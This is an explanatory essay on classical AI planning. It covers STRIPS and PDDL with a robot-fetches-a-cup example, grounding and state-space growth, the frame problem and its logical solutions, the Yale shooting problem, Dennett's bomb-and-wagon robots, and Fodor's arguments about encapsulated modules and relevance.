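# Restricting what an AI planner may consult: encapsulation, predefined domains and the frame problem

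## What does a planner consult, and how can that be restricted?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to work out a course of action in advance. A planner takes a description of the world, a set of actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The successes listed in Nau's *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (2007) include the control software of the Mars rovers, a planner for sheet-metal bending machines and a program that won the 1997 world championship of computer bridge.

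AI planning grew out of work on Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute whose planner was called STRIPS. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) pointed out in *STRIPS* that a puzzle or board game needs only a simple table to record its state, while a robot needs a large number of facts about its own position, the objects around it, open spaces and boundaries.

Each additional fact or object can multiply the situations that a planner's search may have to cover, so designers limit what the planner may use. But someone, or some program, must judge what the task does not need, and that judgement may be wrong.

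### Fetching a cup

Suppose a robot is in the study, a cup is in the kitchen, and someone wants the cup in the study. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, written as the set of facts that are true in it. The starting state here is

{robot-at(study), at(cup, kitchen), hand-empty}.

Each of these facts is a *fluent*, a fact or quantity that actions can change. The *goal* is a set of facts that must be true at the end, in this case only at(cup, study). An *action* in STRIPS notation has preconditions (what must be true before the robot can perform it), an add list (what it makes true) and a delete list (what it makes false). Three actions are enough for this household:

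| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| move(?from, ?to) | robot-at(?from) | robot-at(?to) | robot-at(?from) |
| pick-up(?item, ?room) | robot-at(?room), at(?item, ?room), hand-empty | holding(?item) | at(?item, ?room), hand-empty |
| put-down(?item, ?room) | robot-at(?room), holding(?item) | at(?item, ?room), hand-empty | holding(?item) |

The words with question marks are variables, or parameters, and stand for any suitable object.

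Say the robot has already moved to the kitchen, so that the state is {robot-at(kitchen), at(cup, kitchen), hand-empty}. All three preconditions of pick-up(cup, kitchen) are in that set, so the action is applicable. To compute what follows, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, use the standard rule:

new state = (old state − delete list) + add list.

Taking away at(cup, kitchen) and hand-empty leaves {robot-at(kitchen)}. Putting in holding(cup) gives {robot-at(kitchen), holding(cup)}.

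The order of the two steps matters. Under the rule, the action move(study, study) deletes robot-at(study) and then adds it again, so the robot stays in the study. The lecture notes *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) reverse the steps, which would leave the robot in no room.

The frame problem is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect. Nilsson and Fikes got around it by naming only what an action changes and assuming that everything else persists. This is why robot-at(kitchen) remained true after the pick-up, although the action's description doesn't mention it.

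A *plan* is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing the goal. Each action must be applicable in the state that the previous one produces. Here the plan has four steps: move(study, kitchen), pick-up(cup, kitchen), move(kitchen, study), put-down(cup, study).

The example is classical planning, which assumes that the planner starts with complete knowledge of the state, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. These are large simplifications. According to Nau, Mars exploration and sheet-metal bending satisfy none of the classical assumptions.

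### From description to search

Most researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee devised for a planning competition in 1998. PDDL splits the description in two. The *domain* is the vocabulary and the action descriptions, which a designer writes once for a family of problems. The *problem instance* supplies the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. For the cup, the two files look like this (move and put-down follow the same pattern as pick-up):

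```
(define (domain household)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room item)
  (:predicates (robot-at ?r - room) (at ?i - item ?r - room)
               (holding ?i - item) (hand-empty))
  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?i - item ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (at ?i ?r) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (holding ?i) (not (at ?i ?r)) (not (hand-empty))))
  ...)

(define (problem fetch-cup)
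  (:domain household)
  (:objects study kitchen - room cup - item)
  (:init (robot-at study) (at cup kitchen) (hand-empty))
  (:goal (at cup study)))
```

PDDL has no separate delete list; the word "not" in an action's effect marks a fact to delete. To send the robot for a book tomorrow, the user writes a new problem file and leaves the domain unchanged.

The committee's manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), describes the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain and leaves out "advice" about which actions suit which goals. The physics can allow impossible starting states. For example, a problem file for the household domain can place the cup in both rooms at once. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) cites earlier work that criticises PDDL for giving designers no reliable way to rule out such states.

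The starting state in the problem file lists only what is true. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything not listed is false, so nobody has to write that the robot is not in the kitchen or not holding the cup. A domain can be declared "open-world" instead, but the closed-world assumption is the default in the 1998 manual, and recent papers such as *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) still use it.

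Before searching, most planners replace the variables in the general action descriptions with every suitable combination of objects, a step called *grounding*. With two rooms and one item, move has four grounded forms (including two that go from a room to itself), while pick-up and put-down have two each. The same substitution gives six fluents. Since each can be true or false, there are 2⁶ = 64 describable states, but the robot can reach only six of them because it can be in either of two rooms and the cup can be in three places (the study, the kitchen or the robot's hand).

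These numbers are small only because the house has few objects. An action with three parameters, any of which can be any object, has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grounded forms with 10 objects and 1,000,000 with 100. Types reduce the number, because a planner need not consider picking up the kitchen, but it may still be too large. In Aiello and Georgievski's freight example, with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the action of loading a container onto a truck alone has 45 million grounded forms. Some planners avoid part of this work by leaving the variables in place and reasoning about the general descriptions directly. Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, try a compromise, grounding some of the facts and none of the actions.

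The number of states grows even faster, because each extra true-or-false fluent doubles it. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes the states as the corners of a cube with one dimension per fluent. With 100 fluents, the cube has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all. A sensible planner instead follows promising paths, which may lead it to the goal early. Still, computer scientists would like planning to be *tractable*, meaning that the time and memory it takes grow at a manageable rate, usually polynomially, with the size of the problem. STRIPS planning in general has no such guarantee, and Bylander proved it PSPACE-complete in 1994.

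### Vocabulary, stored knowledge and the current situation

"Giving the planner less information" can mean several things. Suppose the kitchen floor is wet, the robot slips on wet floors, and the planner returns a plan that sends the robot straight across the kitchen. The information that the floor was wet could have failed to reach the planner in at least three ways.

A planner cannot consider a fact that its vocabulary cannot express. The household domain has no predicate for wetness, so no state can record a wet floor and no action can require a dry one. More sensors would not help, because the planner could not represent their readings. The PDDL manual gives an example of how much can depend on one predicate. Someone has a dictionary, a briefcase and a paycheck at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase, and wants the dictionary and the briefcase at the office but the paycheck left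 at home. The domain has a predicate for being inside the briefcase and a clause by which moving the briefcase moves its contents, so a planner can work out that the paycheck has to come out first. Without them, the planner would have no way to get the dictionary to the office, and it would not predict that moving the briefcase also moves the paycheck.

Alternatively, the robot may have an adequate vocabulary and the fact may be in its memory (someone mops on Fridays, and today is Friday), but the planning process may have no access to that part of the memory. A limit on which stored knowledge a process may use while it works is called encapsulation, a term that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made central to a theory of the mind. An agent with many possible jobs will store far more than one job requires. *Task Scoping* (2020) gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that must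 be ready to craft weapons, build shelter and cook, and so needs a model that covers all of these. When its goal is to make a bed, what it knows about food and shelter is irrelevant.

In the remaining case, the planner has the word and can access everything in memory, but it has no information about the state of the floor today. The limit here is on which part of the current situation the planner can observe. Nau describes this limit with a function from states to observations. An observer can deduce the exact state if every state produces a different observation, but can only narrow down the possibilities if several states produce the same one. In Nau's example, a sensor gives the location of a robot cart but not the location of the container it is supposed to carry.

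The closed-world assumption causes problems under partial observation. If no camera covers the kitchen and the problem file therefore omits at(cup, kitchen), the planner treats every statement that places the cup somewhere as false, rather than treating the cup's location as unknown. Pick-up then never becomes applicable, and the planner reports that no plan exists.

### Who sets the limit

In the household example, the designer restricts what the planner may consult by writing the domain in advance. The domain leaves out wet floors, so they are absent from every problem instance, whatever its goal. Designers can go further and build a planner for a single job. Nau calls such planners domain-specific and says that most planners in practical use as of 2007 were of this kind, although they are unlikely to work on any other job without major changes. As a middle course, the designer can give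 a general planning program extra knowledge about the domain, such as rules for discarding unpromising branches. This kind of planner searches less because it has more information, so a narrow search does not by itself show that anyone has restricted what the planner may consult.

A program can also set the limit for each task by removing parts of the planning problem before the search begins, which is known as *pruning*. *Task Scoping* presents a method that takes a large model and a goal, removes what the goal does not require, and passes the rest to any ordinary planner. Canonaco and colleagues use a large language model for this. Before grounding, it reads the domain and problem files and proposes objects, predicates and actions to delete. In their example, the kitchen is stocked with meat, fish, vegetables and dairy, and the goal is tagliatelle alla bolognese, so the seafood and all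 roasting actions can be deleted.

Finally, the agent may select what to consult as it works. STRIPS did a simple version of this in 1970. Nilsson and Fikes expected that applying every applicable action to every state would produce an impractically large tree, so they had the program compare the current state with the goal, extract the "differences", and look for actions "relevant" to reducing them. In the cup problem, the difference is that at(cup, study) is not yet true. The action put-down(cup, study) would make it true, so its preconditions become the next thing to achieve, and so on back to the start. If the house also contained forty books, the program would never consult their locations. However, it still chooses only among actions that a designer wrote down, and it does not address where a robot with a camera should look.

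Control over what a planner consults can be divided. A designer may fix the predicates, a program may select the stored facts for the current errand, and the robot may decide which cupboard to open.

Tractability is one of two benefits people hope to gain by accepting these limits. Aiello and Georgievski describe a user who owns ten keys and wants to hold a particular one. A planner that searches forward from the starting state has ten versions of the get-keys action to try, but only one if its description includes just the right key. Dropping 10 fluents out of 100 divides the number of describable states by 1,024.

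The other hoped-for benefit is predictability. If a planner's output depends only on a known list of inputs, a person with the list can foresee what the planner will do, or at least test it by varying the entries. The colour of the cup and last week's events in the house cannot alter the four-step plan, because the description cannot include either.

It doesn't include doors, either. If someone has locked the kitchen, the planner still returns the same four steps, which are correct by every rule above, and the robot stops in the hallway. Programs that prune descriptions can also leave out something necessary. Canonaco and colleagues tested their language-model method on 175 planning tasks, and 36 of the pruned versions yielded no valid plan for the original task. With the full descriptions, the same planner failed on 14.

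## What is the frame problem, and how did it become a problem about relevance?

When the robot leaves the study for the kitchen, its planner assumes that the cup will still be there when it arrives. In STRIPS, this assumption comes from the update rule, which keeps every fact unchanged unless the action lists it. A planner that works by logical proof has no such rule and can use only what follows from its premises. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that premises about what an action changes imply very little about what stays the same.

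McCarthy and Hayes were trying to prove that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. They assumed that the caller had a phone book and a telephone, that the book listed the other person, who was at home, and that dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation if the caller has a telephone. The proof failed because these premises didn't guarantee that, after looking up the number, the caller would still have the telephone and the other person would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add that as a hypothesis. They warned that with n actions and m fluents, a designer might have to write mn conditions of this kind, and they called this the frame problem.

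### Painting and moving

A smaller example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, shows where the deduction stops. Two formulas describe two actions:

- Paint(x, c) makes Colour(x, c) true.
- Move(x, p) makes Position(x, p) true.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. By common sense, A is now blue and in the garden, but only Position(A, Garden) follows from the formulas. The painting formula implies that A is blue immediately after the painting, but neither formula specifies what moving does to an object's colour. A conclusion follows deductively only if it is true in every course of events consistent with the premises, and these premises are consistent with A turning green during the move.

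The obvious repair is to write down what doesn't change. Formulas that do this are *frame axioms*, and the example needs two:

- If Colour(x, c) is true, it is still true after Move(x, p).
- If Position(x, p) is true, it is still true after Paint(x, c).

The deduction now succeeds, because painting A makes it blue and leaves it in the house, and moving it puts it in the garden and leaves it blue.

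Two extra formulas are manageable, but most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms. If there are 100 actions and 500 properties, and each action changes three properties, the designer must write 300 formulas about effects and 49,700 about non-effects. Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) double the estimate to about 2 × M × N, because the designer has to state both that true facts stay true and that false facts stay false. Their examples of events that don't change an object's colour include opening a door, electing a new Prime Minister of Canada and using the phone.

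A designer cannot avoid going through the actions one at a time by using a single axiom that anything blue stays blue, a shortcut the philosopher Dennett considers in *Cognitive Wheels*. The axiom is false, because someone may paint a blue thing red. Even the ordinary frame axioms are useful approximations that are not strictly true of the real world, as Juba (2012) remarks in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*.

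### Persistence by default

STRIPS needs no frame axioms because the program, rather than the logic, carries unchanged facts forward from one state to the next. McCarthy and Hayes had already sketched a similar approach, in which the designer attaches fluents to a "frame" and describes each action by naming the fluents it changes. All the others are presumed to stay the same. In STRIPS, Position(A, House) still holds after the painting because it is on neither of the action's lists. This makes all 49,700 frame axioms unnecessary, provided that the designer has listed everything each action changes.

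However, STRIPS notation is too limited for some domains, such as those with simultaneous actions, observations at different times, or constraints that link one fact to another (Vo and Foo, 2011, *Reasoning about Action*). Logicians also wanted to state persistence as a general law that a program could reason with, instead of leaving it implicit in an update procedure. Under this *common-sense law of inertia*, a program assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

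Classical logic cannot express the law of inertia because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The law requires conclusions that can be withdrawn. If someone moved A, it should follow that A kept its colour, but this should no longer follow once we add that the move ended in a pot of paint. Around 1980 several researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

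Raymond Reiter's version uses rules called defaults. The default he proposed for the frame problem, whose history Lifschitz traces in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, lets us conclude that an object keeps a property after an action, as long as this assumption contradicts nothing. After the move to the garden, nothing contradicts the assumption that A is still blue, so we conclude that it is. After the painting, assuming that A is still red causes a contradiction, given that nothing is two colours at once, so the default doesn't apply.

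McCarthy took another approach, which he called circumscription. Under his axiom, a fact persists through an event unless it is "abnormal" with respect to that event. Circumscription then excludes courses of events with unnecessary abnormalities.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea on a very small example. They were at Yale, and researchers now know the example as the *Yale shooting problem*. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots the person. The axioms say that loading makes the gun loaded, that a shot from a loaded gun kills, and that facts persist unless they are abnormal. No axiom says that waiting does anything. The person should obviously end up dead, but the axioms permit two outcomes:

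| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended outcome | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | being alive does not survive the shot |
| Unintended outcome | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | being loaded does not survive the wait |

McCarthy's method rejects a course of events only if another has only some of the same abnormalities and no others. Here each of the two courses of events has a different abnormality, so the method keeps both. Only what is true in both can then be concluded, so the most that can be concluded about the person after the shot is "alive or dead".

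Reasoning forwards in time gives the intended outcome. The gun is loaded and nothing suggests that waiting unloads it, so it is still loaded when the trigger is pulled. The unintended outcome comes from reasoning backwards from the end. If we assume that the person stays alive, since most facts persist, then the gun cannot have been loaded when the trigger was pulled, so it must have become unloaded during the wait.

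People choose the intended outcome without hesitation, but researchers disagreed about which principle justifies the choice. According to Lormand's encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem* (1998), some held that assumptions about earlier times should take priority. Others pointed out that the description contains a reason for the person to die and none for the gun to unload. Hanks and McDermott noted that existing logics could not express a preference based on time order, and that such a preference isn't always right. If several years had passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

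Later work solved much of the problem. Vo and Foo describe how Hudson Turner, in 1997, replaced implications with inference rules. An implication can be used in reverse (the shot didn't kill, so the gun wasn't loaded), but an inference rule runs only from the condition to the effect, which blocks the backwards argument. This also blocks reasoning that people want to do, such as working back to an explanation when someone turns out to be alive after the shot. Vo and Foo find it unclear how Turner's version would allow that.

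Lifschitz also points out that Hanks and McDermott tested only a default form of McCarthy's abnormality axioms, not Reiter's own default. In 1987 researchers discovered that Prolog programs are in effect sets of defaults, so software for reasoning with defaults already existed. By 2001 Reiter's default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre when several elements of its Reaction Control System had failed.

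Under default inertia, a fluent is assumed not to have changed unless the description gives a reason for it to change. The designer therefore has to describe every way in which a fluent can change. Vo and Foo call the assumption that the description is this complete "domain omniscience".

### Listing the causes of change

In 1991 Reiter published a different answer that stays within classical logic. The designer goes through the fluents instead of the actions, and writes down for each fluent which actions can make it true and which can make it false. One formula per fluent, the *successor state axiom*, then covers both change and persistence. Plaisted (2018), in *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus*, gives its general form for a fluent R:

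```
Poss(a, s) → [ R(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ ( R(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s) ) ]
```

Here s is a situation, a is an action, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. Poss(a, s) means that a is possible in s. The condition γ⁺ is true if the action makes R true, and γ⁻ is true if it makes R false. In words, R is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

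For the painted object, assume that painting and moving are always possible. The colour axiom is then

```
Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c)
                         ∨ ( Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d ( a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c ) )
```

If A is red and the action is Paint(A, Blue), then A is blue afterwards, because the action is Paint(x, c) with A for x and Blue for c. The action isn't Paint(A, Red), so A could only be red afterwards by having stayed red. It didn't stay red, because the action painted it a different colour.

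The next action is Move(A, Garden). Because this is not Paint(A, Blue), A can be blue afterwards only if it was blue before and the action did not paint it another colour. Both conditions hold, so A is blue in the garden, a conclusion that does not follow from the two original formulas. A matching axiom for Position, with Move in place of Paint, determines where A is.

The imaginary domain with 500 properties now needs 500 successor state axioms instead of 49,700 frame axioms, although an axiom can be long if many actions affect its fluent. The saving comes from the formula's built-in assumption that γ⁺ and γ⁻ together cover every way an action can change the fluent. If the designer forgets that moving an object into a pot of blue paint also turns it blue, the colour axiom falsely entails that a red object comes out of the pot red.

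Lormand calls such axioms "hugely and implausibly bold", because they assume the designer knows every possible cause of a certain kind of effect. Plaisted agrees that this knowledge may not be available, and suggests limiting the axiom to a chosen set of actions that is sufficient for the planning task. This helps only if someone can tell which actions are sufficient.

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, says that successor state axioms solve the "representational" side of the frame problem, which concerns how much the designer has to write, but not the "inferential" side. A program that uses these axioms still has to work out, fluent by fluent and action by action, that each fact it needs has not changed.

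All of these answers depend on a complete list, either of what each action changes or of what causes each fluent to change. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1987) likewise calls the frame problem "readily solved" when the program has fixed sets of actions and fluents built in. He says it is most acute for an open-ended system, which people may later tell about kinds of events and fluents that its designer did not build in.

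### A spoon in the cup

Even with a fixed list, effects are easy to miss when they are indirect. Suppose that a spoon is resting in the cup when the robot from the household domain goes to fetch it, and that the starting state includes at(spoon, kitchen). The four-step plan is the same as before, and by the STRIPS rule it ends in the state

{robot-at(study), at(cup, study), hand-empty, at(spoon, kitchen)}.

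The spoon is in the study, inside the cup, but if someone asks for it, the planner will send the robot back to the kitchen. Without a record of the spoon, the same plan would have produced no false statements. McCarthy (1985) describes this weakness of STRIPS-like programs in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*. He writes that they work because somebody has debugged the particular facts they contain, and that adding a true fact can make them draw false conclusions.

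One remedy is to define the action so that moving a container also moves its contents, as the PDDL manual does with its briefcase. But then the designer has to add the same clause to every action that can move a container, such as pushing, tipping and carrying on a tray. The designer can avoid this repetition by stating one general law, that whatever is in a container is where the container is, and letting a program derive the consequences.

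Successor state axioms do not combine easily with such a law. If the axiom for position allows a thing to change place only when someone moves that very thing, it implies that the spoon stayed in the kitchen, while the law implies that the spoon is in the study. The designer has to modify the axiom to remove the contradiction. Reiter's default handles this case better. Because the law puts the spoon in the study, assuming that it is still in the kitchen would cause a contradiction, so the default does not carry the old position forward.

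Lifschitz gives this as the reason the designers of the RCS Advisor chose the default over listing causes. On the Shuttle, flipping a switch directly changed only the state of the switch. Every other effect followed from rules that described how the Reaction Control System worked. Somebody still had to write those rules, just as somebody would have to foresee that the cup example needs a rule about the cup's contents.

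### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's story about side effects did much to bring the frame problem into philosophy. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and plans the action PULLOUT(Wagon, Room). The action gets the battery out of the room before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in its memory but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

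The designers decide that the next robot, R1D1, must deduce the side effects of its actions as well as the intended effects. R1D1 makes the same plan and begins to deduce its implications. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

So the designers give their third robot, R2D1, a method for tagging each implication as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant and putting each one on a list, and the bomb explodes again.

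R1 fails in the same way as the planner that loses the spoon, and Dennett traces the failure to the STRIPS convention that nothing changes except what the action's definition mentions. A better description of PULLOUT would have saved R1. R1D1's descriptions may be perfect, but it runs out of time deriving true but useless conclusions, and writing the descriptions more concisely would not help. R2D1 spends its time sorting implications, because it has to look at each one before it can ignore it.

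Adding axioms about relevance to a deductive system doesn't help it ignore what is irrelevant. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who observed that the system still produces all the unwanted theorems, plus statements that they are irrelevant. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first going through it all.

Better information about the world would not be enough either. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that has the correct probability of every effect of its actions. Its memory records a probability of 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 needs the last of these and still has to find it in time. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the philosophical problem of induction, which concerns what past experience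 entitles anyone to expect.

Jerry Fodor had raised a similar question in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), asking how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-examine once the robot has begun a course of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. Its memory contains sentences about many things, including the cup's position, the room's temperature, the date and the teapot's colour. The robot must revise the sentence about the cup but not the one about the temperature. If a spoon was in the cup, it must also revise the sentence about the spoon. A simple robot could check its whole memory after each action, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have to repeat an enormous search every time it moved. Fodor also held that no belief can safely be ruled irrelevant in advance, and he used this claim to argue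 for encapsulated modules.

Drew McDermott, who co-wrote the Yale shooting paper, described in 1987 how most AI programs avoid the search. He called it the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. The program updates its record of whatever the action has changed and doesn't examine the rest of its memory. When the robot takes out the cup, the program updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. The amount of work depends on how much has changed, however much the robot knows.

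This strategy would have saved R1D1, which had no need to prove anything about the walls, but R1 would still have lost its battery. A program can follow the strategy only if it can tell which parts of its memory the action affects. A robot that updates only its beliefs about the cup is left with a false belief about the spoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sleeping dog strategy therefore leaves open the question of how a robot could tell that it had revised everything it needed to. Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

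### Did the philosophers change the subject?

Lormand reports that Hayes and McDermott protested that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original frame problem. McCarthy's reaction to Dennett in February 1985 was milder. He proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow question and finding another for the general one, and he liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem". He also agreed with McDermott that formalising non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. But the following year McDermott and Hanks published the shooting example and wrote that "wishful thinking" lay behind the claim that circumscription was a solution.

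The complaint is fair about the logical problem. Deriving that a blue object stays blue in the garden doesn't require explaining how a robot picks out the one relevant fact from everything it knows. But the wider meaning did not begin with philosophers. Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, a report from the institute that built Shakey, already defined the frame problem as the difficulty of creating and maintaining "an appropriate informational context" at each stage of solving a problem. This definition is closer to Dennett's question than to the problem of how many axioms the logic needs.

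Dennett apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for stretching the term "frame problem". He argued that if solving the narrow problem merely moves a deeper difficulty elsewhere, the deeper difficulty deserves the name. The technical solutions give his argument some support. With them, the designer no longer has to list what stays the same, but must still give a complete account of what changes, which requires having already judged what matters.

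Lormand considers the philosophers' problems only superficially related to the original frame problem, but still thinks that researchers must address them if they want to understand human thought as computation. People can make a midnight snack (Dennett's example) without first considering that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and a theory of how they think has to explain how they do this.

This section uses *frame problem* only for the question in logic that McCarthy and Hayes raised, and uses a different name for the problem about relevance. The frame problem in this sense is largely solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "more-or-less solved", and Seager reports general agreement that more than one logical formalism avoids or limits the multiplication of frame axioms.

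The *relevance problem* is how an agent finds what matters to a task without examining everything it knows. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that it would defeat most AI projects until researchers gave up explaining intelligence by internal representations. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, considers this conclusion too hasty. Lormand points to more conservative proposals, which rely on search by rules of thumb and on familiar ideas about how memory works. Someone who only wants a useful program can often avoid the dispute by choosing a narrow task and deciding beforehand what is relevant to it.

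McDermott thought philosophers were asking for too much, since people also overlook consequences they had all the information they needed to foresee, as beginners at chess do. Perhaps a robot needs only a rough limit on what it considers, and can accept some mistakes. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how to draw the limit.

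## Does encapsulation explain how thinking can be fast?

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor argued that people see, hear and understand speech using *modules*, specialised systems that each handle one kind of input and cannot consult the rest of what the person knows. Because a module has little to consult, it can work fast. Fodor thought that no such limit applies when people decide what to believe or do, and he concluded that nobody knew how a computer could make such decisions.

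Other philosophers agreed with him that fast processes have to be encapsulated but, unlike him, inferred that the whole mind must consist of modules. If both sides are right that speed requires encapsulation, anyone who wants a fast planner has to restrict what it may consult.

### What a module cannot use

The standard illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which consists of two lines of equal length with different arrowheads:

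```
<------------------------>

>------------------------<
```

When the arrowheads are large, the lower line looks longer, even to people who have measured the lines and found them equal. They believe the lines are equal and would say so if asked, but this belief does not affect the process that produces the visual impression.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that an encapsulated system, in Fodor's sense, can use only its input and the contents of its own database. For example, a module for understanding English receives sounds and uses its internal grammar of English to work out which sentence the speaker intended. It does not use the listener's beliefs about the weather, even if the sentence is about the weather.

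Fodor listed nine typical features of modules, of which encapsulation comes closest to being essential. Another is speed, by which he meant roughly half a second or less. He cited an experiment in which people saw each picture for 167 milliseconds and matched pictures to descriptions with 96% accuracy. Encapsulation is supposed to help explain such speed because it reduces how much information a module has to process.

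A robot's cup detector could work the same way, by comparing a camera image with its own set of cup shapes. If the robot has a record that the only cup in the house is broken, the detector cannot use it, and may mistake a photograph of a cup for a real one. But because it cannot use such records, its work does not grow as the robot learns more about the house.

### Why Fodor thought that thinking was different

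The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the core of Fodor's argument. With his views on perception and on the prospects of psychology included, it has seven steps:

1. A perceptual module is fast because it uses only its current input and its own database.
2. The mind's central systems decide what to believe and what to do.
3. This work is isotropic and Quinean.
4. An encapsulated system cannot do isotropic or Quinean work.
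5. Therefore the central systems are not modules.
6. Computational models succeed only with processes that psychologists can study in isolation from the rest of the mind, as they can study modules.
7. Therefore no known kind of computation explains how people decide what to believe and what to do.

A process is *isotropic* if anything the agent knows might turn out to be relevant to it. Fodor took the idea from the way scientists confirm hypotheses, where "our botany constrains our astronomy". For example, nineteenth-century physicists' estimates of the sun's age counted against Darwin's theory because they seemed to leave too little time for slow evolution. Nobody could have foreseen from a list of biological facts that the sun's age would be relevant.

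A process is *Quinean* if the support for a hypothesis depends on features of the agent's beliefs as a whole. Fodor named this property after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that evidence tests our beliefs together rather than one at a time. Fodor's examples of such features are simplicity and conservatism, which means not changing established beliefs without good reason. Whether a hypothesis makes a theory simpler depends on what else is in the theory, so nobody can tell from the hypothesis alone.

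Fodor thought that people arrive at ordinary beliefs in much the same way. Suppose a cup is missing from the kitchen. The explanation might involve a visiting guest, a birthday party next door or a running dishwasher, so the search for an explanation is isotropic. A guest who took the cup to bed would explain its absence, and so would a burglar who broke in and stole nothing else. But believing in the burglar would require changing many other beliefs, about the locks, the alarm and what burglars want. Judging that the guest is the better explanation is therefore Quinean.

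The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects to the comparison with science. Scientists work together, keep written records and may take centuries over a theory, while a person thinks alone, often without notes, and has seconds or minutes. Wilson (2004) similarly argues in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* that even if simplicity and conservatism are standards of good reasoning, this doesn't establish that anybody's mind conforms to them.

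Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, think nothing could fit Fodor's description of the central systems. They take isotropy to require that a system never consider only an arbitrary selection of the evidence that might be relevant. They argue that no physical system, including a computer, could meet this requirement. If they are right, people don't meet it either, and psychologists need to explain a more modest ability.

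These objections weaken the third step but do not refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument only needs thinking to be fairly global, even if it is less global than science. People sometimes solve a problem at work by remembering something about their garden, which a system with access only to facts about work could not do.

Fodor pessimistically proposed a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", according to which the more global a mental process is, the less people understand it.

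### An argument from the nature of computation

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor gave another reason to think that existing theories could not explain thought. He had long defended the classical computational theory of mind, on which thoughts are sentence-like representations and mental processes respond only to their *syntax*, that is, to which symbols they contain and how those symbols are arranged. Syntax is local, in that a mental representation keeps the same syntax whichever other thoughts accompany it, just as a word keeps the same spelling in every sentence.

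Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. It greatly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there, even though its syntax is the same in both cases. Fodor argued that if the thought's effect on a plan depended on its syntax, it would complicate every plan equally, which it doesn't. Since people take account of such complications when they plan, he concluded that their thinking cannot consist entirely of classical computation.

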